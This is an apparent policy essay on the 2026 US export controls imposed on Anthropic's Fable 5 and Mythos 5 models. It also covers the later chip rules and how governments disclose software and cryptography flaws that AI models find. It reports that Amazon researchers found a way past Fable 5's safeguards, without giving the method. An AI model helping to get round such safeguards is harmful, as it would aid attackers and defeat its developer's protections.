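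Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, relied on two provisions in his 12 June letter to Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

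The military-intelligence provision covers particular countries, but Lutnick demanded a licence for every foreign person, including Britons and Canadians. The government could answer that a Chinese agency can open an account from anywhere, which is a reason to check who the users are but a weak reason to treat a Toronto bank as a likely front for Chinese intelligence.

Four members of the House, two from each party, also questioned the procedure in a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the act requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

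### Weights, answers, or any use at all

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished three things Washington might be trying to control: a model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model.

Legally, export controls fit the model's weights best, because the weights are a file that somebody could copy and send abroad. But Anthropic's customers never receive that file. They send requests to a computer that the company controls and get answers back. A control on weights would therefore leave every foreign customer connected and mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Such a control would matter more for a country such as Australia, which wants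 companies to host models on its soil, because the weights would have to be sent there.

The government could arguably control the model's answers. A working exploit is information someone needs to carry out a cyberattack, and the regulations already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so the exploit might count as controlled technology. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that Lutnick's letter did not say which controlled items the models were necessary for. The exploit also doesn't exist until a user asks for it, and nobody can apply for a licence for each answer, so the control would depend on filters that stop the dangerous ones. The case for a complete ban as a precaution therefore depends on how well Anthropic's filters worked, because if they did work, there was little reason to ban everything else the model does.

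A ban on any foreign use is the broadest option and has the weakest legal basis. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that export law was written for things that cross borders, while a hosted model stays in the United States and only access to it goes abroad. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June.

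The House seems to have agreed that the law had a gap. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items covered by the regulations. BIS had argued for the bill. The Senate has not passed it, and if it doesn't before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Commerce therefore chose the option that would stop foreign customers, but that option had the least support in law. Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, argued in its lawsuit that the department had exceeded its authority.

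### The rule that covered only weights

The Biden administration had tried a narrower approach in its last week. BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. It mostly concerned chips, but it also created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Exporting these weights anywhere would need a licence. BIS believed that no existing model met the threshold but expected some to do so soon, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

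The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. This was sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model when foreigners can download a bigger one. But it meant that a Chinese company could in principle have freed American models from the control by publishing a very large model of its own. The number of operations was also only a rough guide to hacking ability. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, for example, got much better at hacking through extra training on an existing model.

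The rule treated allies more generously than the June order did. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists eighteen countries whose licence applications would receive a presumption of approval, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Applications from all other countries would face a presumption of refusal, even those from Poland and Estonia, which belong to NATO.

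After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule formally remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, so the category for weights still existed when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He did not rely on that category, probably because it would not have stopped anyone from using the models.

### Eighteen days in June

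The order covered both the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, but the government treated them differently as the dispute went on.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to vetted partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for any foreign person; withdrawn for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | Still unavailable | Allowed for a list of US organisations |
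| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Access restored, with wider partner access still under discussion |

The government tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to a person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, then reported a way past the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

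On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also cites a company source, who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a threat to national security but giving no details. The written order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick required a licence for transfers "to any destination worldwide" and threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, while keeping its older models available.

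Talks followed almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and allowed the organisations named in an annex to use Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), there were more than 100 of them, including major companies and government agencies. The organisations' foreign employees could use the model, as could Anthropic's. Lutnick said nothing about Fable 5. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

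Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the return date as 1 July. Even then, access for the company's foreign partners was not fully restored. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to the wider group of American and international organisations in Project Glasswing. The company no longer legally needed a licence, but it evidently did not feel free to act alone.

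Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the 30 June letter in which Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no appeal. The precise terms of the commitments are not public.

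### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides accept that Amazon reported a way past the safeguards. They disagree about how serious it was and about what Anthropic did next.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave most of the administration's account. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Amodei refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials also worried about China. Semafor reported that they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close Chinese links, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company.

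Anthropic replied on 12 June that officials had given it only spoken evidence, and that the bypass revealed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. By 30 June, after studying the report with the government, it had added that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it said that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code, and that several weaker models found the same flaws.

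Anthropic ran those tests itself, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who had read the research, also thought the order was a mistake. By Anthropic's account, testers from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The evidence on severity therefore favours the company. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether Amodei turned down a reasonable request. If the company was given 90 minutes and no details, it had good reason to refuse, though an official who had spent hours asking would naturally call that obstinate.

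The bypass can't explain the whole order. Mythos 5 came with fewer safeguards, so a trick for defeating Fable's filters gave Mythos users nothing new. The fear of diversion to foreign military intelligence better explains why the order covered both models. But if that was the main worry, it should also have applied to other developers' strong models, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control them. OpenAI's limited release two weeks later suggests that officials did come to worry about more than one company, although they made a request to OpenAI instead of issuing an order.

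### What the order achieved and what it cost

The order worked in the narrowest sense, because for two weeks no customer anywhere could use either model, including any foreign spy who had signed up for Fable 5 under a false name. A government could not have recalled a program that people had already downloaded.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter probably made little difference to attackers, because they could get the same help from models that stayed on sale. It also increased the number of harmless coding requests that were blocked.

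The promises Anthropic made in June may matter more. It offered officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for government research, and its reports on attackers before publication. Some of this continued work the two sides had been doing for nearly two years, so only the increase can be attributed to the order. Officials might have got that increase by negotiating, but the threat of another shutdown surely made agreement quicker.

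The controls mostly harmed people who had done nothing suspicious. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that restricting foreign access also shuts out foreign AI safety institutes. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but an order prompted by doubts about those safeguards barred its staff from testing them further.

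Critics have overstated the effect on AI companies' staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers out of their own models. But many people born abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents, and the law doesn't treat them as foreign persons. The share locked out must therefore be smaller, though still large enough to hurt the labs. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* claims that Anthropic could have complied only by firing its foreign employees, but it could have withdrawn their access instead. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

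Many analysts think the order did the most harm by helping Chinese competitors. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* explains how. If controls are too strict, buyers switch to other suppliers and other countries build their own products, because even an inferior product is better than none. American companies also lose sales that would have paid for their next generation of products.

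The argument is sound, but the evidence for it is weaker than its supporters suggest. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model any firm could download and run. They call this a response to Washington. The advertising may have been a response, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before June. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have happened before the order, and low prices explain it at least as well.

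Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August that shares in a Chinese AI company on an American trade blacklist had roughly doubled after the suspension (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Investors evidently expected the company to win customers, but the senators don't name it, and if it was Z.ai, its new model would account for part of the rise. None of this shows how many foreign customers left. Contracts take months to change, and the controls lasted eighteen days.

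The clearest harm so far is that companies building on an American model now have to plan for it suddenly becoming unavailable. Spencer Fane's lawyers advise clients to write that possibility into contracts and to consider requiring suppliers to show they could switch to another model. Following this advice means keeping a substitute ready, and that substitute will often be Chinese.

### Encryption and intrusion software

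The US government has tried twice before to control exports of security software, and both attempts went badly. Under the encryption controls of the 1990s, companies could sell only "export-grade" versions of their programs abroad, with keys short enough for a well-equipped attacker to break. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case.

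The weakened encryption that US export controls produced lasted much longer than the controls, most of which had gone by 2000. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick them into using one. Americans were exposed along with everyone else because they used the same software. This is a good reason not to sell foreigners a deliberately weaker security tool when they share so much code with Americans.

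The encryption case is a poor guide to how fast a control on AI will collapse. PGP was a small program that one person could write from published mathematics, and anyone with a copy could keep it for good. Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, and it became unavailable worldwide in one evening. A rival needs a great deal of computing power and several months to replace it. The comparison fits open-weight models such as Kimi K3 much better, since nobody can recall the copies, and it would also fit a closed model whose weights had been stolen.

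The wording of the Wassenaar controls on "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences, caught defenders as well as attackers, a problem Moussouris spent years trying to fix. BIS proposed an American version in 2015 and withdrew it after many objections. Wassenaar's members agreed on exemptions for defenders in 2017, and the American rule that included them took effect in 2022.

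Export officials faced the same difficulty in June, because a defender and an attacker can make the same request. But the Wassenaar rules applied to people exchanging code and information, where nobody could watch every exchange, while the developer of a closed model sees each request and can refuse it, ask for identification or close the account. That makes finer rules possible, such as allowing foreigners to repair code but not to write exploits. It is discouraging, though, that defenders waited more than eight years for the Wassenaar rules to be fixed and a workable American rule to follow, when a rival can now match a leading model in well under a year.

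Wassenaar was also a joint effort, whereas Commerce acted alone in June. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* describes how the United States and its allies jointly restricted exports of computers, semiconductors and machine tools to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Those controls leaked, but they covered physical goods, and the main alternative suppliers had agreed to them. The June order had neither advantage. China now supplies the main alternative to American models and has no reason to help.

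### Back to chips

The administration has not published an export rule for AI models since June. Its main new rule, which BIS announced on 15 November and put into effect four days later, concerns hardware. It also abolished category 4E091, so no current export rule names model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the government removed the related control on weights that foreigners train with American equipment.

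American law already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but it was less clear whether they could rent them in a data centre in another country. The rule now requires a licence if a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies could have exported more than twice as much without a licence. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get one. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is American-owned.

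Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when someone uses the rented computing power to train models for those companies or supply models to them. A Chinese firm therefore can't easily avoid the rule by hiring a foreign developer to do the training.

WilmerHale's lawyers question whether BIS has the authority for all of the new rule. BIS once advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and the bill that would settle the matter has not become law. In a press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final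 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Controls on chips are a better way to keep a lead than controls on users. They slow down potential builders of rival models while letting an ordinary bank or hospital in an allied country keep using American ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser object that three years of chip controls did not open a lasting gap, and that the gap narrowed. But it might have narrowed faster without them, and computing power is still the American companies' biggest advantage. Their objection is stronger over the long run. After Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying it, even though it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. China apparently prefers a few years of weaker hardware to lasting dependence on American suppliers, and if its chipmakers succeed, the controls will matter much less.

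Chip controls also can't take back what a rival has already trained. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a month before the November rule, and anyone can run it on hardware that is already outside American control.

### How controls change concentration

Inside the United States, the June order concentrated access. Commerce's list of more than 100 organisations favoured large companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. A small American software firm with no foreign employees lost Fable 5 for the full eighteen days, although the order did not prohibit the firm from using it. Anthropic had chosen its first partners privately, and officials then chose from a similar pool, also without publishing criteria.

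A lasting rule of the same kind would favour the biggest developers too. To keep selling at home while obeying it, a company would have to know the nationality of every user, including people who reach the model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a customer's internal tools may send requests to a controlled model automatically, so the customer's foreign employees could be using the model without knowing it. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in an evening. Given time, it could probably build a system to do so, as it has since done for its vetted programmes, but a start-up would find this much harder. Reddie expects firms that have to monitor their users for the government to become gatekeepers for the technology. Commerce would then depend on them to enforce its rules, and their commercial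 interests differ from the public's.

Export controls give foreign buyers a reason to try Chinese models and other governments a reason to fund their own. After the order, Japan's Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. More organisations then have a capable model, and Washington can switch off fewer of those models. But still only two countries can build a leading model, because chips and electricity cost as much as before. Many customers who leave American providers would therefore end up with downloaded Chinese models, which nobody can take away from them but which are months behind on cyber work.

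Washington could reduce that incentive without giving Chinese or Russian agencies access. A published list of approved countries, like the eighteen in the Diffusion Rule, would let allies know before the next scare whether they were approved, and Commerce could still cut off a particular customer by letter. The November rule stopped applying that list to model weights and did not provide a replacement.

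## What governments do with flaws they learn of first

The White House order of 2 June invites developers to give officials early access to new models, so officials can use them to look for software flaws before almost anyone else. When they find one, they can tell the software's maker, who will fix it for everybody, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. Fixing a flaw in Windows protects American hospitals, but also foreign ministries whose email American spies would like to read.

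Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows' file-sharing code, for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The NSA's late warning protected people who had installed the fix, but many had not done so in the two months since its release.

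### How Washington decides

The United States decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP, where "equities" means the stakes that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published its charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. An agency that learns of a new flaw sends it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other members, who have five to agree or object. If they can't agree, an Equities Review Board votes. The government should tell the maker within seven business days of deciding to disclose a flaw. If the board keeps the flaw secret, members reconsider it every year.

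Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce, Defense, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through Defense and the FBI through Justice. Civilian departments therefore have more votes than the intelligence agencies, at least on paper. But the NSA keeps the records and probably finds most of the flaws, so the Commerce Department has to judge the value of keeping a flaw secret largely on the word of the agency that wants to keep it secret.

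Members ask how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm the adversary could do, and whether a patch would reach most users. They weigh the answers against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations. They also consider the damage to American companies and to relations with allies if it became public that the US government had known about the flaw.

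The process handles few flaws. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten they had earlier decided to keep secret. It did not say how many they were still keeping secret. Anthropic alone sent maintainers more than 5,000 reports in the seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. A committee that allows five business days for comments on each flaw could not review them at that rate. A government that searched code with the best models would therefore have to disclose most of its findings automatically or let the agency that found them decide alone.

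The VEP also does not cover flaws that private firms find and keep, so a flaw found by an AI company is outside the process until an agency hears of it. Officials can accept a flaw, from an AI company or anyone else, under a confidentiality agreement that limits what they may disclose. An agency can also buy the use of a tool without getting a description of the flaw it exploits, as the FBI did in 2016 when it paid an outside firm to open the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI said it therefore had nothing useful to submit. The charter is only executive policy. A 2017 bill, the PATCH Act, would have put the process into law, but Congress never passed it.

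### Two days to tell Beijing

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that make network products, a category covering most hardware and software sold in the country, to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rules encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry too, but don't require it.

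The rules also generally forbid publishing a flaw before a fix exists, and they bar anyone from giving an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai can report a Windows flaw to Microsoft, but can't sell it to a foreign buyer such as the Zero Day Initiative.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology expects companies to report flaws to it early, even when the rules don't clearly require it. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud division found Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a logging tool used in much of the world's software, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool and could write a fix. In December the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with the cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry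 too.

In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team. The team's partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, as well as a university and a security firm with past links to military hackers. This is good evidence that spies could see the reports, but it doesn't show that they used any particular one to develop an attack.

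Evidence about actual use is more indirect. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that a rise in Chinese hackers' use of zero-days probably reflected the first full year of the rules, though a rise in one year could have other causes. A 2017 study by the security company Recorded Future found that a national database run by the Ministry of State Security usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart, but was unusually slow with some that Chinese hackers were exploiting. The study predates the two-day rule, so it shows that the ministry already had a motive for holding back flaws and a habit of doing so. The rule later gave it many more flaws to choose from.

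Beijing does not seem to have responded to Mythos by hiding more flaws. Mosk reasoned that if it had, researchers would have had to publish more flaws in Chinese products through independent issuers abroad, and fewer researchers would have studied those products. The independent issuers' share didn't change, and more outside researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products than before. His data record when flaws became public, so we can't tell from them whether an intelligence officer had read about the flaws first.

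China sets a deadline for companies but none for the state. The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) sets deadlines only for government agencies. Neither country's law requires the government to tell a product's maker about a flaw by a fixed date.

### What spies lose when software gets fixed

Under the VEP, an intelligence agency gives up a flaw it can exploit only when the government decides to disclose it. AI-led repair takes that decision away from the government, because Mozilla will fix a flaw in Firefox whether or not the NSA was relying on it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that when models search the code of important systems, companies will find and patch flaws that governments have held for years, intelligence sources will "go dark", and every serious intelligence service will use AI to look for replacements.

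The article also claims, without evidence, that a number of the flaws Mythos found were nation-state exploits built over decades. Some of these flaws, such as the FFmpeg error, look like ordinary mistakes. The main argument doesn't depend on this claim, since spies and defenders search the same widely used programs and will often find the same holes.

Agencies therefore have a reason to slow the repairs. They could ask a developer to delay a model, keep the list of approved users short, or prolong a review. There is no public evidence that an American agency has done any of this to protect its own access. It would be hard to detect, though, because a review meant to protect the public looks much the same from outside as one meant to protect a spying operation.

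But repairing a flaw in Windows or a Cisco router shuts out Chinese and Russian hackers along with American ones, and the United States has a lot to protect because its banks, power grid and armed forces all run on that software. The case for repair is even stronger if Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive American systems within hours, as the official quoted by the Associated Press said. Anthropic's bar on Chinese firms complicates the trade-off, because it leaves their code less thoroughly repaired and so easier for American spies to enter. Nobody has shown that this was the purpose of Anthropic's terms.

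AI also shortens the time a flaw stays secret. A 2017 study by RAND, an American research institute, looked at some 200 exploits and found a rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year. At that rate, others would find about 16 out of 100 hidden flaws within three years. If AI models raised the rate to 50 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, others would find about 88, and some of the finders would be attackers.

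An agency could adapt by testing whether the best available model can find the flaws in its stockpile, then reporting those the model finds and keeping those it misses. This would be sensible and would get many flaws fixed, but it would also give the agency a strong interest in seeing each new model before anyone else. Even when fixes are available, The Cipher Brief expects water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals to go unpatched for years, leaving them open to any country's spies.

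### The weaknesses of December 2026

The first big public test of this relationship concerned the mathematics of encryption. Encryption scrambles data using problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve without a key. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut to the answer. Software makers can't patch it, so everyone who uses the method has to replace it. In 2024, NIST published standards for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

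In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies said the findings don't affect NIST's new standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

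VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. At least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

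On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced publicly that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They did not think the danger was immediate or widespread, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards immediately. In the accompanying guidance, described in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved, including some that secure websites and sign software. It did not say that anyone had weakened those methods, so the list does not show which algorithms the discoveries affect.

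Two days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical work on lattices, the mathematics behind the main new standards, and many people assumed the warning referred to it. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, and the companies later confirmed that the two were unrelated.

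The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency made the request some weeks before the warning and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, and the NSA did not immediately answer AFP's request for comment. Faisal also relays a report by The Information that Mark Chen, who heads research at OpenAI, ordered staff in mid-November not to use the company's models on mathematics that might undermine encryption. The timing fits an NSA request, but Chen may have acted on his own.

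In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether they had paused testing. They defended such testing as good practice and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's report, published by Khaleej Times as *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the statement as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing, which reads too much into it.

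*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret to the NSA. He expected the threat to remain a national security matter, out of criminals' reach.

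The EU seems to have received less. Its spokesman said that day that Europe shared the American assessment, according to Bangla Mirror's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). But *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, a summary of a Politico report in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, describes European officials having to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europe to get the essential facts late and considered this a serious problem.

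### A warning without the method

One difference from an ordinary software flaw helps explain why this case went fairly smoothly. A government that reports a Windows flaw to Microsoft soon loses the use of it. Here officials could tell everyone to replace the old encryption without explaining its weaknesses. People can act on that warning because the new standards are public, and the government gives up less. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere store large amounts of encrypted data that they can't yet read. New encryption protects future messages but not the recorded ones. If the weaknesses ever lead to a working attack, whoever knows the method could use it on the stored data.

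The NSA has kept this kind of secret before. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the DES encryption standard discovered a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against it and, after talks with the NSA, didn't publish the technique. Academics rediscovered it around 1990 and used it against other ciphers, including one whose designers, at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, had not known to guard against it. DES users were safer because IBM and the NSA knew about the attack, but users of other ciphers relied on weaker designs for years.

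This time the public got a warning, which is much better, but it is impossible to judge how promptly it came. On 1 October the NSA announced measures to protect government systems against quantum computers. According to VandeHei, the agency was already talking to the AI companies then, but the companies have withheld the dates, so nobody outside can tell whether it knew of these weaknesses.

The case is encouraging for supporters of government control. The companies went to officials though no law required it, and VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and deal with an encryption crisis. Theft is also a concern. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. But the NSA's own hacking tool EternalBlue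 was stolen, so moving secrets there doesn't make them safe.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of how the government has handled encryption, but this part of his account should trouble supporters of control. Review is formally voluntary, but if officials can block a model in private, the public can't see whether they treat competing companies alike, or whether a delay protects users or an intelligence operation.

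The case somewhat supports giving chosen defenders early access, since the findings came from testing models before release. But the head start went mainly to the two companies and the government. A hospital's suppliers can move to the new standards without knowing which algorithms are weak, but they can't tell which of their old systems to replace first.

Advocates of openness can argue that two companies made discoveries separately, so others will too. The companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". This is a good argument for a quick warning, but it doesn't justify publishing the methods now, when American agencies have until 2035 to finish replacing the old cryptography. The best evidence for openness is the new standards. NIST organised the search for replacements and gave the results to everyone, including people in countries that no American agency would brief.

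The problem is worst for countries outside Washington's closest circle. Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* reports that a draft EU law, presented on 25 November, would let Brussels set binding deadlines for the switch if advances in code-breaking justified them. Brussels can hardly judge that without knowing about the advances that Washington and two American companies already know about. Better access to models would only partly reduce its dependence on them, since a European agency with Mythos would still lack the unreleased models that found the weaknesses.

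### What would make first notice safe

A government is a reasonable choice to hear about a dangerous flaw first if rules limit what it can do with the information. The most useful rule would be a deadline for ending secrecy. Under the VEP, members review a secret flaw once a year, but open-weight models have been catching up with leading ones in four to seven months. Anyone who downloads such a model could therefore find the flaw five to eight months before the review. Secrecy should expire after the customary 90 days unless a named senior official renews it in writing.

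Cryptography needs a different deadline, because 90 days is far too short to replace a method that half the internet uses. The deadline should apply to a public warning about which methods to abandon first, while the attack itself stays secret. Other code-breakers would still learn where to look once an algorithm is named, so officials might justify a short delay while the most important systems switch to another method.

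Companies also need a promise that the government won't use what they report to break into anyone's systems. Otherwise, an AI developer that reports every flaw would be giving the NSA free material for hacking, and its foreign customers will notice. An agency could get around the promise by finding the same flaw itself with the same model, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it had. Sending reports first to CISA, which has no spying role, would leave a record of when the government learned of each flaw and from whom.

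Allies should learn of a flaw at the same time as American agencies, under an agreement made in advance. Britain's briefing shows that Washington can do this when it wants to. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so the agreement could limit what is shared to the affected product or algorithm, the urgency and the recommended replacement, and leave out the method. According to Clubic, Germany's cybersecurity agency has said that further advances might force much shorter deadlines for the switch. The agency would need the shared facts to set those deadlines.

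Independent review is the hardest rule to get right, because the reviewers must see secrets and be willing to criticise the people who hold them. There are some precedents. Before publishing its lattice papers, Anthropic shared the results with the government and a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. In Britain a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees how the signals intelligence agency GCHQ decides which flaws to keep secret. An American panel could include cleared cryptographers and someone from outside the intelligence agencies. It should see the discovery dates and every request to delay research or a model, and publish yearly figures for flaws received, flaws kept secret and the average time taken to tell the maker.

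Congress could attach such rules to the American AI Security Act, which would give the NSA every covered model before release. The agency would then be the first to learn of many more flaws, and a charter that an administration can rewrite in private would be a weak safeguard.
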